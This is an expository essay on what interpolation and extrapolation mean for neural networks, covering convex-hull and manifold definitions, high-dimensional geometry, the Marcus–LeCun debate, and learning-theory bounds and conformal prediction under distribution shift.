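# Interpolation versus extrapolation in the novel outputs of high-capability models

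## What interpolation and extrapolation mean for a trained model

Interpolation means estimating an unknown value from known values on either side of it, while extrapolation means estimating a value that lies beyond the known ones. Researchers in artificial intelligence use both words for what a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings tuned on examples, does with an input it has not met before. The distinction matters when nobody has checked a model's answer. Suppose a model that has been right wherever people could check it predicts the strength of a material that no laboratory has made. The model's record seems to support the prediction if the new case falls within the range of those already checked, but may offer little support if it falls outside that range.

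Whether that reasoning holds depends on what "among" and "beyond" mean, and people use both words in several ways when they argue about neural networks.

### The model and its data

Training data are the examples used to adjust a model's parameters. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, distinguishes them from test data, which developers use to evaluate the model on examples that were not in its training data. The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples were drawn. It also assigns probability to examples that could have been drawn but were not. An input is out of distribution when it comes from a different distribution, possibly from a region with no training examples.

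A base language model has learned only to predict text, from a very large body of writing. Its developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. The model has then also learned from its own attempts, so a claim that some output goes "beyond the training data" could mean beyond the original text, or beyond the text and the attempts together.

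A checked case is an output whose correctness is supported by something other than the model that produced it, such as a laboratory measurement. In mathematics, that support can come from Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. A proof that passes is a checked case no matter how little it resembles the training data, so whether an output is interpolation or extrapolation matters most when there is no such check.

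### Where the words come from

Both terms are much older than computing. *A Chronology of Interpolation* (Meijering, 2002) traces the first mathematical use of the Latin verb *interpolare* to a 1655 book by John Wallis, and the practice to Babylonian astronomers, who filled gaps in their tables of planetary positions. In 1909 the mathematician Thiele described interpolation as the art of reading between the lines of a numerical table.

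Statistics pairs the two words largely because of Andrei Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener. Kolmogorov's short note *Sur l'interpolation et extrapolation des suites stationnaires* (1939) considered a stationary sequence of random quantities, meaning here that the correlation between two terms depends only on how far apart they are. His interpolation problem was to estimate one term from the *n* terms before it and the *n* terms after it, while his extrapolation problem was to estimate a term from earlier terms only. In both, the estimate is a weighted sum of the known terms, with weights chosen to minimize the average squared error. The note gave no proofs, and Kolmogorov returned to the subject in *Interpolation und Extrapolation von stationären zufälligen Folgen* (1941).

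Wiener came to the same problem from anti-aircraft gunnery. In a 1950 address, *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory*, he recalled wanting to predict an airplane's future position from general statistics of how airplanes fly and from its own recent flight. His book on the subject, *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*, circulated as a classified memorandum in 1942 and was published openly in 1949.

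In this tradition, extrapolation is a forecast with a calculable error, not a kind of failure. Forecasters can calculate the error because they assume the future follows the same statistics as the past. In today's vocabulary, Kolmogorov and Wiener extrapolated in time while staying inside the distribution. Their setting was also simple because a position in a time series is a single number, the date, so it is clear whether a missing date lies between known ones. An image or a sentence needs hundreds or thousands of numbers to describe it, and "between" no longer has one obvious meaning.

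### Four senses in current use

The most exact of the modern definitions uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains a set of points. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a new input interpolation if it lies inside the hull of the training inputs or on its boundary, and extrapolation if it lies outside. A point **x** is in the hull of the points **x**₁ to **x**ₙ when it is a weighted average of them:

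**x** = λ₁**x**₁ + … + λₙ**x**ₙ, where every λ is zero or more and the λs add up to 1.

In a blog post, Ruis (2021) illustrates this with a square whose corners are (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) and (1,2). The point (1.5, 1.5) is inside because it is the average of the four corners. The point (2.5, 2) is outside because no weighted average of the corners can have a first coordinate greater than 2.

Many researchers find this definition too literal, because natural data do not spread evenly through the space that contains them. They cluster on or near a manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. François Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* explains the idea with images of handwritten digits in the chapter "Fundamentals of ML". Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 numbers, and nearly all possible grids show nothing recognizable. But any two real digits are connected by a path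 of intermediate images, along which one gradually turns into the other and every image still looks like handwriting. Interpolating in the manifold sense means finding a new case on such a path between known cases. The hull formula instead averages two digits pixel by pixel, which usually produces an image that is not a digit.

The same point can count as interpolation in one sense and extrapolation in the other. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) gives an example with two artificial neurons, each of which responds most strongly to one position on a line and more weakly on either side of it. Two positions on the line serve as training data, so every position between them is interpolation. When the same positions are plotted by how strongly the two neurons respond, the line becomes a curve. The convex hull of the two training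 points is the straight segment joining them, and all the positions in between fall off that segment, even though only the coordinates have changed.

Writers on language models more often define interpolation by the training distribution, using the word for whatever the training text covers well. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), for example, concerns language models asked to generate scientific data, in one case for a circuit containing diodes. Below 0.3 volts the circuit behaves like an ordinary resistor, which the paper counts as interpolation because text about Ohm's law is abundant. From 0.3 volts upward the diodes distort the response, which the paper counts as extrapolation, and it reports that the models' performance collapsed there. The classification rests partly on what standard engineering textbooks contain, which is a reasonable but indirect guide to the training text. *Perturbation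 is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines extrapolation more broadly, as the ability to give reasonable answers to any context unseen in training. Nearly everything a deployed model does would then qualify, since users almost never type a prompt that occurred word for word in the training data. But an unseen prompt may still be in distribution, because it may be the sort of prompt the training distribution makes likely.

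The remaining sense concerns what the output is made of. Recombination means making a new output from parts or methods that were each present in the training material, and Freeborn lists the recombination of memorised fragments among the explanations that sceptics offer for the models' successes. When a model succeeds on a new combination of parts that it learned in other combinations, researchers call this compositional generalisation. This sense is difficult to apply because whether an output counts as a recombination depends on the size of the parts. Every English text is a recombination of single letters, but very few new texts are recombinations of whole arguments. Saying that a proof "only recombines" known material is therefore not very informative unless the reader also knows how large the known pieces were and whether finding the combination was itself the hard part.

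Learning theory uses "interpolation" in an unrelated sense, which causes confusion. A model is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits its training data with zero error, and the "interpolation threshold" is the size at which a model first does so. These terms describe how a model handles the examples it has seen. A large enough network can reach zero error on digit images with randomly shuffled labels, but what it learns from them is useless for new images. Balestriero and colleagues explicitly set this usage aside.

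### One example in every sense

In a simple example, objects are either red or blue, square or round, and large or small. These three features allow eight combinations. If red, square and large are each coded as 1 and their alternatives as 0, the combinations are the eight corners of a cube. A model trains on seven of them, all except the large red square at (1,1,1).

The large red square is extrapolation by the hull definition. Each of the seven training items has at least one 0, so its coordinates add up to at most 2. The coordinates of any weighted average of the seven also add up to at most 2, but those of the missing corner add up to 3. Likewise, every other corner of the cube lies outside the hull of the rest, and the same is true in more dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues built a test data set from the corners of an eight-dimensional cube for this reason.

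The large red square has very little new in it if we consider it as a recombination of parts. Red, square and large each occur in three of the seven training items, and each pair of these features occurs too, in the small red square, the large red circle and the large blue square. Only the combination of all three is missing, and a model that handles it correctly has shown compositional generalisation. The same case can therefore be correctly described as extrapolation, based on its position, or as recombination, based on its parts.

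Whether the large red square is in distribution depends on why the training set contains only the other seven kinds. Suppose someone drew twenty training examples at random, with all eight kinds equally likely, and the large red square never came up. The chance of this is (7/8)²⁰, or about 7 per cent. The large red square is then in distribution but unseen. If someone instead removed it on purpose, its probability in training was zero and it is out of distribution, even though the twenty examples could be identical in both cases.

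The manifold sense depends on what lies between the cube's corners, which the cube itself does not specify. For example, a small red square might grow until it is large and then fade to blue. The small red square and the large blue square are both in the training data, and the large red square lies on the path between them. A model that had learned this path would be interpolating along it when it produced the large red square, even though that square is outside the hull. If the objects do not change and nothing exists between the corners, there is no path and the manifold sense does not apply.

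These classifications also don't show whether the model's answer will be correct. A model that has learned to add up the features will answer three, which is right if the task is to count the 1s. But if the true answer departs from that pattern only when all three features occur together, the seven training items contain no evidence of the exception.

### How the dispute arose

The current argument goes back to *Deep Learning* (2018) by Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. Marcus divided generalisation into interpolation between known examples and extrapolation beyond the space of the training examples, and held that neural networks can only interpolate. The essay set off a public quarrel among deep learning researchers in 72 hours, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018).

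Marcus's main illustration was a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they received. The numbers were written in binary, and all the training numbers were even. The networks reproduced the training numbers (say 2, 4, 8 and 12) and some new even ones, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network would return 14. Adding hidden units or layers made no difference.

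In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. The networks made this error because every even number ends in 0, so they had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. This is a harder test than the large red square, where each feature value had occurred in training. Here one of the parts was missing from training, and odd numbers were extrapolation by position, distribution and parts. An early reply, *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018), argued that the task is surprisingly easy for a model whose structure links distant regions of the input space, and that this kind of failure is common throughout machine learning. On that view, the experiment exposed a weakness of a certain kind of model, not a limit on learning from examples.

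By the "training space" Marcus meant a cloud of points around the training examples, and he counted 6 and 14 as interpolation. But numbers written as 0s and 1s are corners of a cube with one dimension per digit, and each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others. Marcus's networks therefore extrapolated successfully to 6 and 14 by the definition that Yann LeCun's group adopted three years later.

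Balestriero and colleagues in LeCun's group addressed the common belief that networks work well because they interpolate. They argued, from a theorem and from measurements on image data, that in more than about 100 dimensions a new input almost never falls inside the hull. They held only that position relative to the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will do, and called for geometrical definitions that track performance better, though many readers took the paper as a rebuttal of Marcus. Bonnasse-Gahot replied that typical networks do interpolate in the low-dimensional space underlying their internal activity. Ruis, quoting Hume on controversies that stay open for a long time, suspected that the disputants meant different things by the same terms.

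Freeborn thinks both camps are probably right, because most predictions lie outside the hull but are close to interpolation on the manifold. He also thinks networks are likely to do poorly once they leave the manifold. That second claim is the one to test when deciding whether to trust an unchecked answer. If nearly every input lies outside the hull, so do nearly all the inputs the model has already answered correctly, and being outside the hull is no reason to doubt the next answer.

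## The geometric argument that high-dimensional learning is extrapolation

The claim that nearly every new input lies outside the convex hull of the training data depends on how many training examples it would take to enclose one. Balestriero and colleagues start from an idealized case in which N training points and one new point are drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. They credit Bárány and Füredi (1988) with a theorem about this case. As d grows, the chance that the new point falls inside the hull of the training points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it.

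That threshold is about 51 points in 20 dimensions, 1,092 in 30, 671,000 in 50, and 11 trillion in 100. Even a thumbnail photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, because each pixel needs three numbers for its color. No data set could hold enough photographs of that size to pass the threshold.

The requirement is so large because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the share of the volume within a distance r of the center is r^d. Half of all random points in a disc lie more than 0.71 from the center, but in 100 dimensions half of them lie more than 0.993 from it. A flat cut through a typical new point, at right angles to the line joining it to the center, slices a thin cap off the ball. If no training point falls in that cap, they all lie on the other side of the cut, and no weighted average of them can reach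 the new point. The cap's share of the volume shrinks very quickly as d grows.

### What the 1988 theorem proves

The theorem as printed in the 2021 paper is wrong, but correcting it strengthens the conclusion for points in a ball. The 1988 result concerns the probability that none of the N points lies in the convex hull of the others. As d grows, this probability tends to 1 when N is 2^(d/2) divided by any fixed positive power of d, and to 0 when N is 2^(d/2) multiplied by a fixed power of d above 3/4.

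The two versions contradict each other when N is, for example, 2^(d/2)/√d, which is ten times the printed threshold in 100 dimensions. The printed version implies that a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull. But the 1988 result implies that N + 1 such points are almost certainly all corners of their hull, so the new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the other N.

The all-corners condition fails if even one of the N points is interior, and a large set will contain such a point while the hull still fills only a tiny part of the ball. A typical new point falls inside the hull only once the hull fills most of the ball, which takes far more data. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) show in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* that if N is (d/2x)^(d/2) for some fixed x, the chance that a new point falls inside tends to e^(−x) as d grows,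 which is one half when x is about 0.69. The base d/2x grows with d, whereas the printed threshold has a constant base of 2.

That result is a limit for very large d, but the cap gives a minimum in any dimension. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives upper and lower bounds on the share of the ball that such a cap fills. The third column below uses these bounds to show how many training points it takes for the cap to hold one on average, when the new point is at the median distance from the center. The last column gives the paper's threshold for points from a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve.

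| Dimensions | Printed threshold, 2^(d/2)/d | Ball: points needed to put one in the cap | Gaussian threshold, e^(d/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 2 × 10¹³ | 22,000 |
| 30 | 1,092 | 10²² | 3.3 million |
| 50 | 671,000 | 10⁴¹ | 72 billion |
| 100 | 11 trillion | 2 × 10⁹⁵ | 5 × 10²¹ |

The Gaussian figures are also limits, and probably too low in small dimensions. In 7 dimensions e^(d/2) is 33, but Ruis estimates from the paper's simulations that an even chance of interpolation takes about 250 points.

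The amount of data needed for a new point to fall inside the hull depends heavily on the distribution, and the correction can go in either direction. Bonnet and colleagues also cite an older result for training points that are random corners of a cube. Their hull fills most of the cube once there are more than about 1.21^d training points in d dimensions, or 240 million in 100 dimensions. Training sets of that size exist, so Balestriero and colleagues overstate their case when they write that interpolation almost surely never happens on any data set with more than 100 dimensions. But in all of these cases the amount of data needed grows at least exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is enough for their argument.

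### Why a low-dimensional manifold does not help

Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, but they may vary in only a dozen or so ways. Balestriero and colleagues argue that the dimension that matters is d*, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing all the data. This can be much larger than the number of ways the images vary, because a curved manifold with very few dimensions can bend through a flat subspace with many.

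A circle is the simplest example. It is a one-dimensional manifold because one number, the angle, fixes a position on it, but the smallest flat subspace that contains it is a plane. Because the circle curves, every point on it lies outside the hull of all the others. If the training points are one degree apart, a new point on the circle still counts as extrapolation under the definition, even though it lies outside their hull by at most 1/26,000 of the radius.

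Balestriero and colleagues tested the point with simulations of 500,000 trials each. They first drew data from Gaussian distributions of increasing dimension, and the number of training points needed to keep the chance of interpolation constant rose exponentially. They then drew data from a one-dimensional curve that bent through more and more dimensions, and the number again rose exponentially, even though one number was still enough to locate any point on the curve. Finally, they placed four-dimensional Gaussian data in spaces of increasing dimension without bending it, and the extra dimensions did not change the number of training points needed. Ruis repeated all three simulations, with far fewer trials for the second and third, and found the same pattern.

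Compressing the data does not easily avoid the problem. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that N points can be projected into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them, but the number of dimensions required grows with the logarithm of N. If N is as large as 2^d, that number exceeds the original d, and the projection saves nothing. Two-dimensional pictures of high-dimensional data can also mislead. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular visualization methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where every corner lies outside the hull of the rest. All eight methods lost this information, and their pictures gave a strong false impression of interpolation.

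### Measurements on images

In the same paper, Balestriero and colleagues measured how often real test images fall inside the hull of their training images, using three standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small color photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They reduced each image either to a patch from its center or to a blurred version with fewer pixels, and gradually increased the number of values they kept, up to 147. That is 19 per cent of an MNIST image, 5 per cent of a CIFAR image and less than 1 per cent of an ImageNet image. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of values grew, and became negligible long before that number reached the size of a full image.

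If a new image were a weighted average of training images, you could reproduce any patch of it by averaging the matching training patches with the same weights. So if the new image's central patch lies outside the convex hull of the training images' central patches, the whole image lies outside the convex hull of the training images.

A defender of interpolation could answer that networks do not work on raw pixels. Each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers, called features, and new images may fall between old ones when described by these features. Balestriero and colleagues tested this on ResNet18, a widely used image-recognition network that describes each image with 512 features. They selected 10, 20 or 30 features at random and counted how many test images lay inside the hull, both for a version trained on ImageNet and for an untrained version with random settings. For comparison,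 they mixed the pixels at random into 512 numbers, a "random projection". The three figures in each cell give the percentage of test images inside the hull for 10, 20 and 30 dimensions.

| Data set | Trained ResNet18 | Untrained ResNet18 | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95, 52, 14 | 94, 21, 0 | 83, 12, 0 |
| CIFAR | 92, 21, 0 | 88, 23, 0 | 89, 41, 15 |
| ImageNet | 90, 26, 1 | 91, 30, 3 | 81, 48, 22 |

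Most images are inside the hull with 10 features, and very few are with 30. The argument about patches applies here too, so an image that lies outside on 30 features also lies outside on all 512. Training does not generally bring new images into the hull. With 30 dimensions, the trained network leaves fewer CIFAR and ImageNet images inside than the random projection does. It leaves more MNIST images inside, but that figure of 14 per cent has an uncertainty of 12 percentage points.

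These results also fit the Gaussian thresholds much better than those printed in the faulty theorem. The training sets held 50,000 images for MNIST and CIFAR and a million for ImageNet. If the printed thresholds of 51 for 20 dimensions and 1,092 for 30 were even roughly right for such data, nearly all test images should have been inside in both cases. The MNIST and CIFAR training sets were a little above the Gaussian threshold of 22,000 for 20 dimensions, where between 12 and 52 per cent of test images were inside, and far below the threshold of 3.3 million for 30 dimensions, where hardly any were.

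### Interpolation along a learned manifold

According to the programme note for LeCun's interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, he concluded from this work that it is specious to describe neural networks as interpolating, because in high dimensions everything is extrapolation. Most people who describe them that way accept the geometry but mean something else by "interpolating".

François Chollet is the best known of them. In the third edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet and Watson compare natural data to a crumpled sheet of paper, which has two dimensions but fills a three-dimensional ball. Training uncrumples it. A network computes a smooth function, and training adjusts it in small steps, so at some stage the function roughly follows the shape of the data. Moving along the learned surface then approximates moving along the data's actual surface, and the network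 can interpret a new input by relating it to nearby training inputs.

Without a further condition, manifold interpolation excludes no interesting cases. On a connected surface of two or more dimensions, one can draw a path between two training examples through any third point, so every recognizable digit would count as interpolation. Chollet and Watson add the condition that the training data must cover the manifold densely, and they hold that interpolation helps only with inputs very close to familiar ones. Placing examples a tenth of a unit apart takes about 10 of them on a line one unit long, but about 10 billion in ten dimensions. The number of examples needed again grows exponentially, but with the dimension of the manifold itself, which may be much smaller than d*.

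The book goes further and warns readers never to expect more than crude interpolation from a deep learning model. It contrasts this with human abstraction and reasoning, which it says can handle extreme novelty. This warning does not follow from the manifold picture, which describes where natural data lie. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network has learned a rule that also works away from the manifold.

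*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) made a similar case about both brains and artificial networks a year before the hull paper. In its curve-fitting example, noisy points follow a parabola. A model with the right form recovers the parabola and can predict beyond the range of the data, provided that the same rule holds there. A very flexible model does not recover the rule, but if the points are dense enough, it predicts well anywhere among them. Hasson and colleagues call this region the interpolation zone, and the flexible model fails outside it. They argue that large networks succeed in the second way, because big data widens the zone until it covers most of what the networks encounter, and the result looks like extrapolation to an observer.

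Their main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that reduces 145,200 pixel values to 128 numbers. Its developers trained it on 200 million images of 8 million people, and it scored 95 to 99 per cent on common benchmarks, including on people who were not in the training data. These new faces are almost certainly extrapolation by the hull definition, since 200 million examples are fewer than every threshold above for 128 dimensions. They are interpolation by the definition of Hasson and colleagues, because the training faces were dense and varied. This second definition leads to the testable prediction that the same network trained only on Western faces should do worse on East Asian ones, since the interpolation zone would be smaller. The hull definition gives no reason to expect a difference, as new faces of both kinds would lie outside the hull.

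Bonnasse-Gahot likewise links good generalisation to how well a network interpolates internally. Roozbeh Yousefzadeh asked how far outside the hull the test images lie, and found that they are outside it, but only to a limited extent. The distance matters because, in the circle example, a new point very close to its neighbors and a point at twice the radius are both outside the hull, but only the second is a cause for concern.

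### Whether lying outside the hull predicts errors

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate and that extrapolation is therefore no sign of poor performance. The second conclusion is sound but limited. Suppose that a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right and that only 10 of the images lie inside the hull. Even if it gets all 10 of those right, its accuracy on the other 9,990 is 94.995 per cent. Learning that an image is outside the hull should therefore lower our confidence in its classification by at most 0.005 percentage points, because nearly all the images lie outside, whether they are classified correctly or not.

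The test images in these collections resemble the training images, so most of them did not require extrapolation beyond the training distribution. The experiments show that networks can succeed outside the hull on familiar kinds of input, but not whether they handle unfamiliar kinds well.

An exercise in *Deep Learning with Python* suggests why the hull is a poor guide. It trains two identical networks on MNIST digits, one with 784 pixels of random noise attached to each image and the other with 784 blank pixels. The blank pixels leave every image where it was relative to the hull. The noise puts each new image well outside, because 60,000 training examples are far too few to enclose a random pattern in 784 dimensions. But accuracy with noise was only about one percentage point lower than with blank pixels. The book presents this as a lesson about spurious correlations. It also shows that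 a network can largely ignore the directions in which an input is new if they have nothing to do with the task, whereas a new value in any direction can put an input outside the hull. One new value in a direction that does matter can make a network fail, as happened when Marcus's networks were given odd numbers for the first time.

The hull is more useful in low dimensions. If engineers describe alloys by three quantities and have measured a thousand of them, most new alloys of the same sort will fall inside the hull, and one that falls outside is unusual enough to deserve suspicion. Krueger and colleagues (2020) also use the hull in few dimensions in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They define extrapolation by the hull and observe that generalization in high dimensions requires it, but they apply the idea to whole training distributions instead of single examples.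 In one experiment the digits are colored, and color predicts the label more strongly in one training set than in the other. Mixtures of the two sets cover only the cases in between. Krueger and colleagues wanted a model that would also work outside that range, on a test set where the link between color and label was reversed. They penalized differences in error between the training sets, which pushed the model to rely on shape instead of color. Two distributions define a single line, so a developer can extend it beyond them to see which way the data might shift.

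Some researchers still offer the hull as a limit on language models. *The Novelty Horizon H_N*, the November 2026 preprint with the diode circuit, places a task beyond a model's reach if the task requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain, or information from after training. The preprint puts Ohm's law inside the hull and the diode circuit outside, but it never measures a hull, and it is not clear how it could have. Two paragraphs have no weighted average until someone chooses a way to turn text into numbers. Language models typically use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and in that many dimensions most new questions about Ohm's law would probably fall outside the hull too.

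The failures in the preprint were real. The language model wrote a script to generate the measurements, and the resistance in its data matched voltage divided by current to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is rounding error. In the real experiment, the mismatch was about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy. However, any script that calculates one quantity from the other two without adding noise will show this flaw, whether the circuit is familiar or strange. The preprint also describes the diode experiment as meeting all three of its conditions at once, so even a complete failure there could not show that the hull was the cause.

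## What learning theory guarantees away from the training data

Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of training examples, and those functions can give completely different answers on all other inputs. Any guarantee about a model's answers away from the data therefore requires an assumption that cannot come from the data.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with a sine wave and a polynomial that approximates it. With a ninth-degree polynomial, the two curves differ by at most about 0.007 between −π and π, so slightly noisy measurements in that range would not be enough to distinguish them. At x = 10, the sine is −0.54 and the polynomial is about 1,448. A developer who expects a repeating pattern can give the model sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x. Every new x then maps to a point on the same circle as the training points, so extrapolation becomes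 interpolation. But if the process follows the polynomial, these inputs prevent the model from extrapolating correctly.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network may have learned the difference between cats and dogs, or it may have learned a rule that gives the right label when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training photographs perfectly, and a network can represent either about equally easily. Nobody seriously expects a real network to learn the second rule, and the explanation must lie in which rules the training method favors.

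### What standard networks do beyond their data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that one common type of network tends to extrapolate in straight lines. These networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so it must eventually become straight in every direction. Xu and colleagues proved that this happens quickly in two-layer networks under idealized conditions (infinite width and infinitely small training steps). Along any line outward from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the predictions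 outside the training range.

Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. It can become as accurate as we like within that range. At x = 1 the curve has height 1 and slope 2, so a network that continues with slope 2 predicts 2x − 1 for any x above 1, which is too low by (x − 1)². At x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. The error is only 0.01 at x = 1.1, but it is 1 at x = 2 and 81 at x = 10, and more examples between −1 and 1 would not reduce it.

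When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated quadratic functions well. A four-layer network of the same units did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. A quantity could instead follow x² up to x = 1 and then continue along the straight line 2x − 1. The training data between −1 and 1 would be the same as for x², but the ReLU network would be right at x = 10, and the squaring network would predict 100 where the truth is 19.

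Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network, given enough data, learns a linear function everywhere if the training examples extend in every direction from the origin. Errors outside the training data were much larger when they held one input constant during training or kept some inputs negative. They compare such training data to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

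Developers can also build part of the solution into the network. In a graph neural network, which works on points joined by links, each point repeatedly combines information from its neighbors. To find the shortest route to a point, one adds each neighbor's distance to the length of the connecting link and keeps the smallest total. If the architecture already handles the nonlinear step of taking the minimum, training only has to teach the network to add, a linear operation that ReLU networks extrapolate well. With suitable designs of this kind, Xu and colleagues obtained good predictions on graphs whose sizes, structures and link lengths did not occur in training. This kind of extrapolation therefore depends largely on the designer, because, as they acknowledge, finding a suitable design takes knowledge of the task or an extensive search.

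Assuming smoothness can also support guarantees outside the training data. *Holomorphic* functions, which include x² and the sine, are so smooth that their values on a short interval determine them everywhere. For these functions, *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives rates at which estimates improve outside the range [−1, 1], provided the method is given a rough estimate of how far out the new inputs lie. Data from inside the range cannot rule out the quantity that switches from x² to a straight line, but this assumption does, because that quantity is not holomorphic.

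### When the distribution changes

Other guarantees leave the shape of the function open and depend on how much more common some inputs become. Let p be the probability density of the old inputs, q the density of the new ones, and W the largest value of q/p. Suppose the correct answer to each input stays the same, and let B be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Then

new error = ∫_B q(x) dx ≤ ∫_B W p(x) dx = W × old error.

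If the old error is 0.1 per cent, the new error is at most 5 per cent when W = 50. When W = 1,000 the limit is 100 per cent, which rules nothing out.

The error can reach this bound. Suppose one scan in a thousand at the original hospital shows a rare implant, and a model misreads exactly those scans. If one scan in twenty at a new hospital shows the implant, W is 50 and the error rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

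W also grows quickly with the number of features. If ten independent features each have a value that becomes twice as common, inputs with all ten values become 1,024 times as common. To keep the new error below 1 per cent, the old error would have to be below about 0.001 per cent. Establishing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 tests without a mistake.

The bound fails where training had no examples, because p is zero there and W is infinite. The old error then contains no information about how the model behaves in those regions. Aaronson and colleagues extend a standard theorem of learning theory using a closely related ratio, but they concede that their extension does not cover most cases people care about, because test data often include points that could never have occurred in training.

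Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found a bound that can remain useful in such cases. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ.

The term ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on the old inputs and how often they disagree on the new ones. Estimating it requires examples from both domains but no labels. The term λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single model in the class can achieve. Measuring λ requires labels from the new domain because it includes an error rate there.

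One of their motivating examples, a spam filter for a new user, shows why λ matters. Suppose the new user receives the same mix of email as earlier users but wants the newsletters that the others marked as spam, and newsletters make up 20 per cent of the mail. Then d is zero, and nothing in the unlabeled email looks unusual. But any filter misclassifies each newsletter for either the earlier users or the new one, so λ is 0.2. A filter that was perfect for the earlier users misclassifies 20 per cent of the new user's mail, which is the most the bound allows.

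The bound can also be far too cautious. For the cats and dogs, λ is zero, because one rule works for both sets of photographs. But the two rules never disagree when the pixel is red and always disagree when it is yellow, so ½d is 1 and the bound is useless.

Aaronson and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee based on sparsity, meaning that a rule uses few features. Suppose the correct rule and the learned rule each use at most k of the n available features. With enough training examples, the learned rule will have low error on any new distribution that matches the old one on the features that either rule uses, no matter how much the other features change. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n. The guarantee covers a network that ignores the pixel, even though no training photograph had a yellow one, but not a network that uses the pixel, because that feature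 has changed. However, nobody can confirm that the two distributions match on the relevant features without knowing which features the correct rule uses.

In an experiment on US census data, simple models learned from Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and were then tested on 58,797 Texans. Models that used about 100 of the 711 available columns scored 86.8 per cent in Texas, while models that used about 700 scored 77.3 per cent. On Californians kept out of training, they scored 87.5 and 87.6 per cent respectively, so a developer who tested only on Californians would have had almost no warning of the difference in Texas. The result fits the theory but does not confirm it, because the features of the correct rule are unknown.

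A recent bound for language models depends more directly on answers from the new domain. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers models that learn from automatically checked answers and then face a different distribution of prompts. It assumes that the checker can also score answers to the new prompts. The guarantee extends from a sample of checked answers in the new domain to other answers in that domain, so it doesn't cover domains where no checker exists.

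### Margins of error under a changed distribution

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to any model's answers and guarantees how often the truth will fall within it. Suppose an engineer has 99 checked cases that the model wasn't trained on and wants a margin that contains the true answer 90 per cent of the time. The engineer ranks the model's 99 errors by size and uses the 90th smallest as the margin on either side of each new prediction. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being within the margin.

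*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapted this to a new distribution by weighting each checked case by q/p, the ratio above. If a kind of case is three times as common in the new distribution, each checked case of that kind counts three times. The method also weights the new case and treats its unknown error as infinite. The margins then hold at least 90 per cent of the time for cases drawn from the new distribution.

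This guarantee requires knowing the ratio of new to old input densities, at least up to a constant factor, at the checked cases and at the new one. In practice, an engineer would have to estimate the ratio from many unlabeled new inputs. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the ratio must be known exactly or approximated well for the margins to hold as often as intended. This is hard to do when each input has many dimensions. The relation between inputs and answers must also stay the same, and new inputs may occur only where old ones could have.

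The margin becomes infinite when an input is unusual enough, which is a useful warning. If the weights of the 99 checked cases add up to 99, this happens when the new input's ratio exceeds 11, because the checked cases then carry less than 90 per cent of the total weight.

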